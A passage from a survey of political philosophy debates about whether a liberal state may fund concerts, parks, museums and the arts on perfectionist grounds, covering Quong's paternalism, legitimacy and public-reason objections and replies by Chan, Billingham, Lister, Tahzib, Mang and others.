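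Parks are the least convincing item on the list. Kulenović admits that a city could fence one and charge at the gate, but notes that fences and guards would make each visit more expensive. Suppose a park costs 300,000 a year to maintain and would cost another 200,000 to fence and guard. The city could open it to everyone for a tax of 3 per resident, or raise 500,000 from visitors and turn away anyone who doesn't pay. When the park is half empty, turning people away doesn't benefit the visitors inside either.

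*Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods* (2023) treats city parks as public goods, using an economic definition that includes goods from which people can only be imperfectly excluded. This definition is sensible because excluding people is often possible but seldom free. It gives the city a good reason to leave a park open that doesn't depend on any view about the value of walking there. But this reason supports perfectionism less than perfectionists might hope, because it also applies to letting people into a half-empty cinema showing a terrible film.

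Quong allows some exceptions among goods that people pay for individually. Billingham mentions Quong's discussion of French bistros, and places them with goods that also benefit people who don't use them. A retired teacher may never eat at the bistro on her street but enjoy walking past its lit windows in the evening. If the diners' spending leaves the bistro 30,000 a year short, and 2,000 neighbours each value the livelier street at 20 a year, the bistro is worth saving. Quong thinks such cases are "likely to be very rare", but Billingham suggests that they may be common, since museums, sporting excellence and parks could all have similar benefits.

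This is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between institutions. The reply also justifies a subsidy only as large as the benefit to other people. To justify the city's concert subsidy this way, someone would have to show that a busy concert hall is worth at least 10 to a resident like Tom, who never goes inside. Even then, a slot-machine arcade might make the street just as lively, in which case the neighbours' enjoyment would give the council no reason to prefer the concert hall. To prefer the hall because music is better, the council would need an argument that doesn't depend on lively streets.

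Kramer's 2015 example, which Billingham retells, comes closer to what perfectionists want. A government funds a festival to create communal solidarity, a warranted sense of fellowship among citizens. Kramer thinks that an entrance fee would destroy this good, because people would meet as fellow customers rather than as fellow citizens. If the government dropped the fee merely because it thought people would otherwise attend less than was good for them, the festival would be paternalistic. If it wants Ruth to come because her presence helps create a good for everyone, it can let her judge how she should spend her evening.

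It isn't obvious that a small fee would do so much harm, since football supporters buy tickets and still feel a good deal of fellowship. A city may still have reason to let everyone in. Kallhoff (2022) argues in *Why Societies Need Public Goods* that public goods support social inclusion and represent a shared sense of citizenship. Whether the festival is a perfectionist policy depends on why the government values fellowship. If the government wants citizens to cooperate and treat one another fairly, most neutralists could agree. If it thinks fellowship is part of a good life, the policy is perfectionist, and a solitary taxpayer who denies that fellowship is part of a good life can make the shared-grounds complaint.

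Kulenović applies similar reasoning to parks, museums and the arts. He thinks public funding has a symbolic role, because citizens use it to declare that something should be open to everyone and protected from the market, whereas paying at the gate turns them into consumers. Quong answers that citizens of a neutral state would still argue vigorously about justice and the common good, and would merely decide for themselves which pursuits are valuable. He also says the state would presumably need to fund these things only if it judged that they wouldn't be readily available at low cost if citizens spent their money as they chose. Even the symbolic argument, he concludes, therefore relies on a negative judgment about citizens' choices.

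Quong's point about availability doesn't always hold. Predicting that no fireworks will take place doesn't require us to think that any resident has made a mistake. The same may be true of a park, if people want it to be open to everyone but can't achieve this by buying individual tickets. Quong is more convincing when he says that few perfectionists would support these policies for their symbolism regardless of whether they improved anyone's life.

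### A wide range of options

Kulenović also argues that worthwhile activities could disappear even if everyone had a fair income. His example is Amy, a Bruce Springsteen fan who accepts that opera is just as valuable but spends her limited money and free evenings on Springsteen. First-rate opera costs at least as much to perform as Springsteen's concerts and has fewer fans, so it may die out. Quong suggested at a symposium that opera lovers could ask people like Amy for donations. Kulenović replied that opera would then depend on its fans' fundraising skills, and that a single bad generation could deprive later generations of it.

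The reply can be made stronger. If Amy is glad to live in a city with an opera house, she gets that satisfaction whether or not she donates, and her donation is unlikely to decide whether the opera house survives. She has the same reason to free-ride as the people watching fireworks from their windows. If she doesn't care about opera at all, the city may still tax her for the sake of other people, including those who are too young to buy tickets. The city can do this without saying that she chose badly, though it has to explain why she owes them the money.

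Billingham extends the argument to the whole range of options in a society. He suggests that this range is itself a public good because it depends on everyone's choices taken together, and nobody in the society can be excluded from it. Suppose that most residents of a city spend their evenings on one or two popular activities. The small theatre closes, then the drama school loses its students, and soon the city has no actors. Each resident may have chosen well, but together they have left everyone with fewer options. One person can't reverse this by buying an extra theatre ticket, so the decline may continue until the state steps in.

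He compares this with Quong's own view of justice. Quong holds that even citizens with an excellent sense of justice need a state, because each needs some assurance that the others will cooperate. This need does not imply that the citizens are unjust. Similarly, citizens with excellent judgment about their own good may need a state to preserve the conditions in which they can exercise it.

This version of the reply avoids the poor-judge claim but is still clearly perfectionist. The city has to decide which options are valuable, because otherwise it could maintain the range by licensing twenty kinds of slot machine. It also has to think that people live better when they can choose among valuable options. Dworkin had trouble with a similar premise about the structure of culture, but perfectionists, unlike him, can admit that the premise is a judgment about the good. A father who thinks that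 a good life needs few distractions may still reject it.

Like Raz's duty to provide options, the argument justifies only as much support as is needed to maintain the range of options. A city with five orchestras may not need to save one that is failing. If it does, it could cover the orchestra's losses directly or cut ticket prices to attract more people. When Ruth attends because of the lower price, the city hasn't acted on an opinion about how she should spend her evening, because it wants to keep the orchestra for everybody. But she is still 5 worse off, and the city has changed her choice on purpose. Whether the city has manipulated her depends, again, on whether she owed her neighbours the money.

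### Funding the arts for cultural literacy

Hume defends arts funding without relying on any view about the good life. He thinks Quong mistakes the private benefit of visiting an exhibition for everything the exhibition contributes to society. A subsidy for trains helps people who live near stations, but if they stop driving as a result, everyone in the city breathes cleaner air. Similarly, an art gallery can charge admission and still contribute to a benefit that reaches people who never visit.

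The benefit Hume has in mind is a culturally literate society, in which people can make sense of themselves and of neighbours who live differently. He borrows Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical resources" for the concepts and other aids that help us interpret our experiences. Novels, photographs and plays add to these resources by engaging our imagination and emotions. For instance, Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* can give white readers some sense of what it was like to be a black American man under segregation.

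Hume describes a woman named Sally who lives happily in a religious community, thinks homosexuality is a disorder and, as far as she knows, has never spoken to a gay person. When a shop with gay, queer, trans and nonbinary staff and customers opens nearby, she is baffled. If the local government has supported gay artists, she may see their books in shop windows or their photographs in public buildings, even though she never visits a gallery. Her neighbours may also have seen the films and plays, and so be able to answer her questions about the shop without repeating her prejudices. Hume thinks Sally gains because her society becomes less confusing to her, and the people in the shop gain because others understand them better.

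Quong might still ask why the state must bring these works to Sally when she could have borrowed a book from the library. If officials want to improve her life and expect her to avoid anything unfamiliar, their motive looks paternalistic. Hume can say that she lacks information, which is partly true, or that the policy is mainly for the sake of the people she misunderstands. The second answer seems better because those people's interest in being treated as equals doesn't depend on whether Sally would enjoy a less confusing life.

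Another difficulty is that schools, travel and language classes also promote cultural literacy. Hume replies that public goods usually depend on several kinds of policy, and that the arts reach many people cheaply and engage their emotions especially well. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare the costs and effects of these policies in detail, as a council would need to do when choosing between an exhibition and a school exchange programme.

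If the argument succeeds, the funding is no longer perfectionist, because Hume values cultural literacy for helping people to act as citizens and recognise one another as equals, not because looking at art makes a life better. He accepts that some art therefore has little claim on public money. Cubist painting, for example, has only a tenuous connection with life in a modern multicultural democracy, and works the public already knows well have a weaker case for support. By his criteria, the city could more easily defend its concert subsidy if the orchestra played the music of a community most residents knew little about than if it played Beethoven to people who had grown up with his music.

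## 2012 to 2023: Chan's answer to Quong on legitimacy, and perfectionist public reason

Perfectionists can answer the charges of manipulation and paternalism, at least for some policies, by pointing to public goods or to duties that residents owe one another. Quong's third objection is that a good reason for a policy does not give the state a right to impose it. This objection would apply even to a state that manipulated nobody and trusted everyone's judgment. Joseph Chan replied to it in 2012. Other perfectionists have since tried to show that their policies pass the neutralists' own test, because every reasonable citizen could accept the reasons for them.

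### A good reason and a right to rule

Quong builds on the philosopher A. John Simmons's distinction between justifying an institution and showing that it is legitimate. We justify an institution by describing its merits. An institution is legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on people and make them comply. A gym may have excellent trainers and low prices, but it can't charge you a fee until you join. Ivan Cerovac explains in his overview of Quong's book for Filozofija i društvo that legitimacy in this sense comes only from the consent of the governed. Quong doesn't demand actual consent, but he agrees that an institution's merits are not enough to make it legitimate.

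Raz had tried to derive authority from a kind of merit. He held that authorities exist to serve the people they govern. His normal justification thesis is roughly that an official has authority over you if you are likely to do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to you by following her instructions than by working things out for yourself. For example, a man with a heart condition already has reason to take the right doses of the right drugs. If he will do this more reliably by obeying his cardiologist than by reading the research himself, she has authority over him in this matter. A perfectionist government could claim authority on similar grounds if it knew better than its citizens which pursuits make a life go well.

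In Quong's counterexample, your aunt knows that you should learn chess, and you would live better if you did as she said. You might be foolish to ignore her, but you wouldn't be breaking any duty, and she would have no right to take money from your wallet to pay a chess teacher. Billingham states the general point that obeying someone may help you comply with the reasons that apply to you without giving that person the power to impose duties on you or the right to enforce them.

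The example is persuasive, though Raz had a possible reply. In later work he limited authority to matters on which acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would include the dose of a heart drug but not chess. This limit denies your aunt authority over you, but it doesn't obviously help perfectionists, who often want the state to promote pursuits much like chess. They can answer that a city which subsidises a chess club orders people only to pay the tax, not to play. They then have to explain the city's right to the 10, and knowing what is good for you doesn't explain that either.

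Quong's own explanation is that a state has legitimate authority because its actions help us do what we already owe to others. For example, people who can afford it owe something to a neighbour who can't feed her children, but they may not know how much, or whether others will contribute. The tax office can settle these questions, and it may enforce its answers because it only makes people do what they already had a duty to do. But you don't owe it to anyone to learn chess, and Quong thinks your fellow citizens don't owe you help with flourishing once you have a fair share of rights and resources.

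This account may exclude more than Quong wants. He accepts that a city can tax residents for fireworks without being paternalistic. But nobody owes the neighbours a firework display, so the tax needs another argument to be legitimate. Perhaps it is unfair to enjoy a show without helping to pay for it. A resident who never asked for the show may not be convinced, and if the argument is sound, perfectionists can try it for parks and museums too.

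### Chan's reply in 2012

In numbered steps, the legitimacy objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A good reason for a policy does not by itself give the state a right to impose it.
2. The state has that right only if the policy helps citizens carry out duties they already owe one another.
3. Citizens have no duty to help one another flourish, beyond giving everyone a fair share of rights and resources.
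4. Therefore, the state has no right to impose policies whose purpose is to help people flourish.

Chan replied in *Philosophy and Public Issues*, and Quong answered him in the same issue. According to Billingham, Chan defended a different view of what makes a state legitimate. Billingham cites the paper as an example of denying step 2, which would mean that a state may act legitimately even where its citizens had no prior duty.

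Ordinary government practice gives this strategy some support. Councils plant flowers on roundabouts and put up statues, and few people think they may refuse to pay their share because they had no prior duty to provide such things. A perfectionist could say that a government earns its right to rule by protecting people's rights and holding fair elections, and may then use that right for other worthwhile purposes. Similarly, a sports club's committee may buy a piano if most members want one, even though nobody joined the club for music.

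A neutralist can answer that authority for one purpose often doesn't extend to another. Your employer may tell you when to start work, but she may not choose your hobbies or deduct the price of chess lessons from your wages. Members who dislike the piano can also leave the club much more easily than citizens can leave a country. So anyone who denies step 2 still has to say what kinds of purpose a legitimate government may adopt, and why helping people live well is one of them.

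Cerovac suggests that perfectionists could use David Estlund's idea of normative consent, and regrets that Quong didn't discuss it. On Estlund's view, if it would be wrong of you to refuse someone authority over you, you are bound as though you had agreed. A driver who stops at a road accident may have to follow a nurse's directions even if he hasn't consented. The idea would help perfectionists only if it were wrong to refuse consent to a concert tax. Tom, who gets nothing out of concerts, will ask why refusing would be wrong. The natural answer, that he owes his neighbours some help in living well, contradicts step 3.

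Raz also contradicts step 3. If residents owe one another an adequate range of good options, a city that taxes them to provide it is enforcing a duty they already had, just as Quong requires. Billingham notes that Quong considers this the most plausible reply open to perfectionists. Quong responds that people with fair shares won't need perfectionist policies unless they choose badly, which is the paternalism objection again. If perfectionists can meet that objection by pointing to public goods, they can meet it here too. Kulenović left legitimacy out of his 2014 defence of perfectionism partly because he similarly suspected that the charge mostly rested on Quong's other two objections.

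The legitimacy objection therefore adds little of its own against Raz. It is a more serious problem for perfectionists who don't claim that anybody has a duty. If a council calls concerts a worthwhile luxury and admits that it owes them to nobody, it has given residents a good reason for the subsidy but hasn't explained why Tom must pay.

Perfectionists may also dispute what counts as a fair share. They might hold that justice requires giving people whatever they need to flourish equally. Quong objects that this would be unfair if people who waste their resources then received more. But if perfectionists hold people responsible for their choices, he thinks they will recommend the same shares as everyone else. Lister, in *Public reason and perfectionism*, argues that they can avoid both results by favouring equal opportunities to flourish. They would still disagree with other egalitarians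 about how to measure an opportunity. Suppose year-long passes to a slot-machine arcade and a music school both sell for 500. Measured by market price, the holders of the two passes have equal shares, but a perfectionist will say that the person with the arcade pass has less.

The difference would shrink if she could sell her pass and buy music lessons, but selling it wouldn't help her in a town with twenty arcades and no music school. Billingham uses Ben Colburn's theory to make a related point. In that theory, justice requires equal access to autonomy, including a broad range of opportunities for different ways of life. People could have equal incomes and still lack such a range.

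### Disagreement about justice

Neutralists can argue more directly against the concert subsidy from the shared-grounds claim, since reasonable citizens disagree about what makes a life good. Rawls probably exempted ordinary arts budgets from the demand for shared reasons, but Quong thinks the demand covers every political decision.

Critics who raise the asymmetry objection reply that reasonable people disagree about justice too. A socialist and a believer in free markets may disagree as deeply as a Catholic and an atheist. If disagreement rules out views of the good as grounds for law, it seems that it should also rule out views of justice, and then a government could hardly pass a budget.

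Quong answers by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. A disagreement is justificatory if the people involved share premises that can serve as a common standard, but draw different conclusions from them. It is foundational if they share no such premises. Quong's example of a justificatory disagreement is about whether the law should let the Catholic Church hire only men as priests. Tony says it should because the Church is a private, voluntary association. Sara says that private organisations already have to obey all sorts of laws, and that a law against discrimination is no different. They agree about which considerations are relevant but disagree about how to apply them.

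Sara and Mike's disagreement about recreational drugs is foundational, because Mike thinks that seeking pleasure through intoxication perverts human nature and Sara doesn't believe that human nature has a purpose to pervert. Quong holds that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory and that disagreements about the good are nearly always foundational. If Tony loses the vote, he has at least heard an argument from values he accepts, but if the state acts on Mike's view, it gives Sara nothing she recognises as a reason.

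Quong has identified a real difference between kinds of disagreement, but it doesn't neatly separate disputes about justice from disputes about the good. Suppose Nora, a Baptist, and her neighbour Omar, who has no religion, both think that friendship enriches most people's lives, and for much the same reasons. They argue about whether a new community centre should have a café or a sports hall, and settle it by asking where lonely people would be more likely to meet. Then they argue about inheritance tax. Nora thinks people may give away what they have earned, and that it is unfair to take it from their children. Omar thinks it is unfair for anyone to start life richer through luck. Each understands the other, but neither can find a further principle that would settle the matter for both.

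In practice, Nora and Omar have more common ground on friendship than on inheritance. Quong can reply that they both value fairness but interpret it differently, so their disagreement about tax is justificatory. But then, by the reasoning Chan used in 2000, agreement that friendship and knowledge are good should also be enough. Lister gives an example of this kind in which Sara and Matthew both value autonomy. She wants drugs to be legal because people should run their own lives, while he wants to restrict some of them because addiction makes people less able to do so. They disagree about the good, but they have a common standard to argue from. In *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, Timothy Fowler and Zofia Stemplowska also criticise Quong's use of the distinction.

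### Reasonable citizens by definition

Quong's reply to these cases is that Nora and Omar are the wrong people to ask. He rejects what he calls the external conception of political liberalism, on which disagreement about the good is a fact about the world that liberals have to cope with, and they try to justify their principles to the citizens of existing societies. According to Cerovac, Quong thinks this would let people's actual prejudices and confusions determine what legitimacy requires, and would make liberal principles depend on whatever most people believe.

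Quong prefers the internal conception. He told Marshall that "pluralism is not an external constraint on liberalism" but a fact about liberal societies specifically, since free people will disagree about the good. On this conception, the state must justify its laws to the hypothetical citizens of a society that already works as liberals hope. These citizens are reasonable in Rawls's sense, but Billingham points out that they also accept the rest of Quong's political liberalism. They think laws need reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, and they hold a liberal view of justice that they put before their other values. Any such view includes basic rights and liberties, gives them special priority, and guarantees everyone adequate means to use them.

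Beyond this, they may believe anything about the good life as long as they put justice first. So we can't assume that they all value friendship, even if every citizen of every existing democracy does. They also can't have a foundational disagreement about justice. If Nora's view of property leads her to deny that everyone should have adequate means, she isn't reasonable in Quong's sense, and her objection to the tax doesn't count against it.

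People whom Quong classes as unreasonable can still vote, stand for office and receive the benefits of citizenship, but the state doesn't have to be able to justify its laws to them. He thinks the state may sometimes limit their rights, for instance when they try to use those rights for unreasonable ends.

This answers the asymmetry objection, but only because Quong has chosen what reasonable citizens believe. Lister calls the asymmetry "a matter of construction rather than a discovery." That is not a criticism if Quong has good grounds for the construction. One of his grounds is that the internal conception shows liberalism to be stable, because people raised under liberal institutions could come to support them. Billingham replies that Quong shows only that citizens who fit his definition of "reasonable" could support these institutions. Quong gives no evidence on whether people raised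 in such a society would fit that definition, which is a question about moral psychology.

### Lister on claims that nobody can reasonably reject

Lister argued in 2014 that a commitment to public justification is neither necessary nor sufficient for strict anti-perfectionism. To show that it isn't necessary, he describes a liberal who thinks the state must respect even the bad choices of people who are rational enough to run their own lives. Her reason is a contested view about the value of autonomy, so she doesn't meet the demand for public justification. But she opposes paternalism as firmly as Quong does, because she wants the state to respect autonomy rather than produce more of it.

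Quong (2014) answers in *Liberalism without perfection*, a set of replies that shares its main title with his book. He imagines shop owners who refuse to serve gay customers on religious grounds. A state that protects the intrinsic value of autonomy might side with the owners, who want to run their shops by their own convictions, or with the customers, who want to live openly without being turned away. Either way, he says, the state forces the losing side to live under a controversial view of the good.

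Both of them have a point. Lister's liberal state avoids the poor-judge claim because it never tells the shop owners that they are bad at running their own lives, but it remains open to the shared-grounds claim because it settles their rights by appealing to a value they may not hold.

Lister thinks that states can hardly avoid making judgments about the good. Legislators who regulate smoking in restaurants have to weigh the health of other diners against the pleasure of smokers. If smokers' pleasure had no weight, a total ban would be easy to justify. Weighing liberty instead of pleasure would still require a judgment about what each liberty is worth, since the liberty to murder a neighbour has no weight. Such judgments aren't paternalistic, because the law protects other people, yet a strict ban on contested views of the good seems to exclude them. Quong's principle therefore seems to rule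 out more than museum subsidies, and he can't defend all of its effects by appealing to the wrongness of paternalism.

Lister also argues that public justification may permit some perfectionism. He develops Chan's 2000 argument that reasonable people can agree on piecemeal judgments about the good. A hermit may reasonably prefer solitude, but Lister thinks it would be unreasonable for him to deny that friendship has any value. Addiction to crack cocaine is bad partly because it damages a person's ability to recognise and act on reasons. Lister thinks no reasonable person would dispute this, even though people do dispute grander ideals of autonomy.

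Quong replied that this depends on how we decide what reasonable people believe. We might define reasonable people partly by their commitment to freedom and equality, then look at real people to find out what else they agree on. Quong thinks this is practically impossible because it would require surveying every existing doctrine. He also thinks the method may be incoherent, since philosophers idealise citizens so that legitimacy won't depend on what real citizens think.

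The practical difficulty seems exaggerated. We can be confident, without having read all their texts, that most religions and philosophies value friendship. The charge of incoherence is stronger. If a new sect taught that friendship was worthless but respected everyone's rights, friendship would fail the survey and could no longer count as a reason for policy. Lister could answer that the sect was unreasonable, but then he would no longer be relying on the survey.

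Alternatively, perfectionists could define reasonable citizens as people who agree about some goods. Quong admitted that he had "no very well developed objection" to this. He only asked why they would want to. If you already believe that friendship is good and that the state may act on this, you could say so without imagining a public that agrees with you.

### Putting the good into the definition

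Billingham takes up Quong's question with a perfectionist internal conception. It has the same structure as Quong's conception, but its reasonable citizens also accept that autonomy matters, that people have duties to promote it, and that goods such as art and friendship have value. If they disagree about a concert subsidy, their disagreement is justificatory, meaning that they share values but differ on how to apply them, so the state may act.

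He gives perfectionists two motives for thinking this way. First, they may believe that some claims about the good, though not most, are beyond reasonable dispute, and may want to show citizens who disagree about the rest that the state still respects them as free and equal. Second, they can use the construction to show that Quong's view has no special claim to justify laws to everybody.

Quong might say that "art is good" is too controversial to count among the basic commitments of liberalism. Billingham compares the value of art with that of public safety, which Quong lets citizens appeal to even though it isn't a fundamental liberal idea either. They may appeal to it because everyone can be expected to accept it and because it protects the lives of free and equal citizens. Art can likewise contribute to their well-being and to the options they need to live autonomously. The comparison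 isn't exact, because not caring about art doesn't prevent someone from living a perfectly good life, as being murdered does. But it shows that Quong already lets in values that his basic ideals only indirectly support.

Quong also cannot easily object that the perfectionist definition excludes too many people, because of how he answered Gerald Gaus. Gaus called Quong's view sectarian because it offers some citizens no reasons they can accept. For example, Gaus would include people who value freedom and equality but weigh them against their religious convictions. Quong excludes them because they might veto laws that liberalism requires, such as a ban on discrimination in employment. He says that the group of reasonable citizens must be the right one, and that a larger group is no better in itself. A perfectionist can give the same defense of a definition that excludes people who see no value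 in autonomy.

Billingham concludes that political liberals need an argument for their own definition, though he doesn't claim that the perfectionist one is correct. He also concludes that the whole method is in trouble if nobody can find a standard for choosing between such definitions. In a 2014 essay that Billingham discusses, Quong argued that public justification is what justice requires between free and equal people who disagree. But this claim presupposes some account of what fair cooperation involves, and perfectionists may think it involves securing good options for one another.

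Collis Tahzib has developed a fuller version of perfectionist public reason, in a 2019 article and in the book *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022). According to Mang's *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences*, Tahzib agrees with neutralists that the state may not act on Christian, Confucian or Aristotelian ideals, even if they are true, because people reasonably disagree about them. He makes an exception for moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. He defines a reasonable citizen as someone who accepts these three values as well as freedom, equality and fairness. Tom can find concerts boring and still be reasonable, but if he denies that artistic excellence has any value, his objection can't block a subsidy for the orchestra.

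Tahzib recognises that this may convince only people who are already perfectionists, so he gives an independent argument about the nature of society. Rawls saw society as a fair system of cooperation, whereas Tahzib sees it as "a fair striving for human flourishing between free and equal persons". He argues that his conception interprets our culture better and fits better with our considered judgments. He counts any policy that follows from it as justified to all reasonable citizens.

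Most of the argument therefore comes before any appeal to reasonable citizens. Tahzib accepts this, and says that asking what such citizens could reject is "strictly speaking dispensable", though it helps to organise our intuitions. That partly answers Quong's question about why perfectionists would bother. It also means that Tom learns little from hearing that all reasonable citizens accept the subsidy. He needs a reason to see society as a shared attempt to flourish.

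Tahzib's state would be fairly restrained. It must secure equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity before it may promote flourishing, and it must balance that aim against improving the position of the worst off. Mang worries that the state would always have to postpone promoting flourishing, because no existing society has achieved fair equality of opportunity. Tahzib might reply that some spending on excellence doesn't slow progress towards fair equality of opportunity. But a city with a million to spend on concerts could usually spend it on its worst schools. Mang thinks perfectionists would have an easier time if they recognised that many excellences are also civic virtues, which help people act well as citizens.

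### Mang between Tahzib and Wall

Mang rejects Tahzib's definition as well. He thinks it relies on the ordinary meaning of "reasonable". When Tahzib says the state may not promote Christianity because reasonable citizens disagree about it, the argument appeals to us because we picture thoughtful, decent people on both sides. If "reasonable citizens" just meant people who accept a philosopher's list of values, their disagreement would be much less impressive. Mang concludes that Tahzib can't give the word a technical meaning and keep the appeal of the ordinary one.

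The same difficulty affects Quong. Failing to justify a policy to all reasonable citizens seems less serious once we learn that these citizens are hypothetical and that some of them may see nothing good in friendship, because Quong left that question open.

Mang's alternative is to ask citizens to justify policies with reasons that are sound and don't depend on any comprehensive doctrine. This is a change from his view in 2013, when he looked for judgments that no reasonable person could reject. The judgment that close relationships enrich a life still qualifies under the new standard. He concedes to Tahzib that moderate perfectionists have been vague about exactly who must be able to accept their reasons.

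This avoids the suspicion that Mang has chosen an audience to suit his conclusion, but it means giving up the claim to satisfy everyone. Quong can point to a citizen who respects other people's rights, sincerely rejects the judgment and still has to pay. Mang can answer that this citizen has received an honest argument that many different people find convincing. Whether that is enough depends on whether respect requires giving people good reasons or reasons they will accept. Moderate perfectionists have to defend the view that giving good reasons is sufficient.

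Steven Wall objects from the perfectionist side. He asks why perfectionists who rely on true claims about the good should avoid comprehensive doctrines. In his review of Chan's book *Confucian Perfectionism*, he argued that a comprehensive doctrine can itself value civility, compromise and a variety of ways of life. A Confucian government, for instance, could base its policies on Confucian ethics without imposing all of it on everyone.

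Mang accepts that such a doctrine is possible and doesn't think philosophers are mistaken to develop one. But he doubts that the citizens of a modern society would agree on it, and without agreement they couldn't use it to justify laws to one another. He finds it unclear how a government could tell them only about the uncontroversial parts, such as the importance of civility, and notes that Rawls opposed hiding part of the justification for political principles from the public. Moderate perfectionists don't face this problem because they don't need a complete philosophical foundation. A council, for example, can show that isolation harms people without settling whether Aristotle was right about human nature.

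Wall's worry that such general values give little guidance is harder to answer, as Mang's treatment of filial piety suggests. Chan wanted to let the state promote Confucian values, including filial piety, as long as it gave reasons that didn't require anyone to accept Confucianism. Mang doubts that this is possible. Many people who value parental care and mutual respect don't value filial piety as Confucians understand it, and he can't see why they would unless they already favoured Confucianism. Chan replied that people of different backgrounds can discuss such values and revise them until they become more widely acceptable. Mang thinks this may happen, but that the state shouldn't promote the values until it does.

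A city might want to pay adults to live near their elderly parents. It can argue that old people are often lonely and that relatives can help look after them, which residents of any religion could accept. But these reasons also support paying a friend or neighbour who visits just as often. If the city pays only sons and daughters because children owe their parents a special reverence, it relies on a reason that many of its taxpayers don't share.

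## 2013 to 2024: whether acting on a low opinion of people's choices disrespects them

Even if every taxpayer accepted the city's reasons for subsidizing concert tickets, the claim that the subsidy treats residents as poor judges would remain. Quong thinks the city demeans residents if it cuts the price because it expects them to choose badly. Perfectionists had mostly replied that their policies imply no low opinion of anyone. From 2013, several philosophers instead granted that some subsidies do rest on a low opinion of people's choices, and asked why that would wrong anyone.

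### Well-founded doubts

A doctor has watched a patient abandon three exercise programmes in three years. She expects him to abandon the fourth, so she asks a nurse to phone him every week. This is paternalistic in Quong's sense, because she acts for the patient's good out of doubt about his willpower. But the evidence supports her doubt, and it seems strange to say that she wrongs him by holding it and acting on it.

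Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, calls this the epistemic justification objection. Quong answers that the paternalist also denies the other person's equal moral status, which no egalitarian can dismiss. Turner doubts that a low opinion of someone's choices implies this denial. If equal status meant an equal ability to choose well, a council with a low opinion of Ruth's choices would be denying it, but nobody thinks people are equal in that way. If it means that everyone deserves the same moral consideration whatever their personal qualities, the council can give Ruth that consideration while thinking her very bad at planning her evenings. Quong could say that officials must treat people *as if* they were equally able. Turner replies that a defender of paternalism would then see no reason to care about equal status, since it would commit officials to an obvious fiction.

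A low opinion of someone's choices also need not imply that she chooses worse than other people. Turner quotes the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, who writes that "errors in practical judgment are normal". Highway engineers put up several signs before an exit because drivers miss the first one, and drivers don't take the last sign to mean that they can't drive.

Collis Tahzib reaches a similar conclusion in *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice*. He asks whether perfectionist policies could have a non-paternalistic justification, then argues that paternalism in Quong's sense is not objectionable anyway. A comparison with tax audits supports this position. Rawls credited citizens with a sense of justice as well as a capacity to pursue their own good. The state audits tax returns partly because it expects some citizens to cheat, which is a low opinion of their sense of justice, yet few people think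 this demeans every honest taxpayer.

Neutralists would naturally answer that inspectors protect other people, whereas the council cuts ticket prices for Ruth's own sake, and how she spends her evenings is up to her. That distinction is fair, but it makes the objection less about the council's low opinion of her choices than about whose decision it is.

### Beliefs that officials may not act on

A teacher marking an exam may know that a pupil understands the subject far better than his answers suggest, but she has to leave that knowledge out of the mark. Raz would say she has an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good those are. Van Oosterum describes how several philosophers have used this idea to explain what is wrong with paternalism. Their use of it helps the opponents of Raz, who is the best-known liberal perfectionist.

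David Enoch and Daniel Groll apply the exclusion to motives. On their approach, Ruth's authority over her own life means that officials should not be moved by the thought that she would be better off at a concert. Jonathan Parry applies it to justification, so her benefit would not count in the policy's favour, whatever the officials were thinking. Parry's version is easier to apply to a council of fifteen people with mixed motives. We set aside the good that concerts would do reluctant residents, and ask whether the other reasons, such as tourism or help for people on low wages, are enough to justify the discount.

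The objection about justified belief doesn't defeat this reply, because the reply doesn't claim that the belief is false or wrong to hold. But a neutralist who gives it must explain why the reason is excluded. If the doctor slipped a drug into her patient's tea, the explanation would be easy, since she would be taking a decision away from him. A discount, however, leaves Ruth to decide whether to go. The tax that funds it takes 10 from her, but so would a tax for street lights. To extend the exclusion to prices, a neutralist needs something like Waldron's complaint that officials who set a price to steer people interfere with their decisions even when the choice remains open.

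### Rival accounts of respect

Which decisions officials may make for a citizen depends on what they must respect about her. Quong holds that they must respect her possession of Rawls's two moral powers. Mills (2013), in *The Problem of Paternal Motives*, compares this with an account on which they must respect her capacity for personal autonomy.

The two accounts differ on some policies. For example, a town might offer free evening classes in budgeting because it expects many young adults to run up debts that would keep them from doing most of what they want. On Quong's account, this is presumptively wrong, and the town needs a good enough excuse. On an autonomy-based account, there may be nothing to excuse, since the classes protect the capacity that the town ought to respect.

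Quong had rejected the autonomy-based account for two reasons. It permits paternalism that protects people's ability to choose for themselves, and it gives autonomy a weight that many reasonable people would dispute. As Billingham explains, Mills thinks both reasons presuppose the political liberalism that Quong is defending. Someone who doesn't already believe that all paternalism is presumptively wrong can regard the permission as a merit, and only a political liberal has to avoid controversial values. Mills also argues that Quong's account succeeds only by relying on what makes the autonomy-based account plausible. This objection has some force, because it is hard to explain why doubts about how Ruth spends her evenings should offend her without mentioning that she has her own life to run.

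Sládeček defends the autonomy argument against the same two objections while still opposing paternalism. A familiar extension of the first objection is that if the state may protect our future autonomy, it could ban tobacco and fried food to keep us alive and choosing for longer. Sládeček would allow prohibitions only where someone is plainly and immediately destroying himself, but he accepts some milder measures, such as tobacco taxes, limits on casino advertising and healthy food in workers' canteens.

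On the second objection, Sládeček denies that autonomy has to be one ideal of life among others. A monk who vows obedience has chosen a life with little independence, and a state that promoted independence as the highest good would have to count his choice as a mistake. Sládeček treats autonomy as a condition that a choice must meet to earn protection from interference, and the monk's choice can meet it. This makes autonomy a less controversial value, but not a neutral one. Sládeček requires people to be able to defend their choices consciously and to tell their own judgments from those they absorbed from their surroundings. A woman who has kept her grandparents' faith all her life without ever separating her own judgments from theirs may not see why her way of living should need to pass this test.

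The autonomy-based account therefore has a drawback for perfectionists. It may imply that a subsidy is not paternalistic, but a council that defends the subsidy by appealing to the value of autonomy must still answer the shared-grounds claim.

### How bad the wrong is

According to Sládeček, Birks (2014) used a pair of cases in *Moral Status and the Wrongness of Paternalism* to show that Quong's account cannot distinguish more serious wrongs from less serious ones. In the first, a man spends all day counting blades of grass. This seems pointless but harmless, and most of us think his friends should let him continue. In the second, he gets pills that would help him count better but might kill him, and a friend takes them away. If the wrong lies in denying the man's moral status, then stopping the counting and taking away the pills should be equally wrong, which hardly anyone believes.

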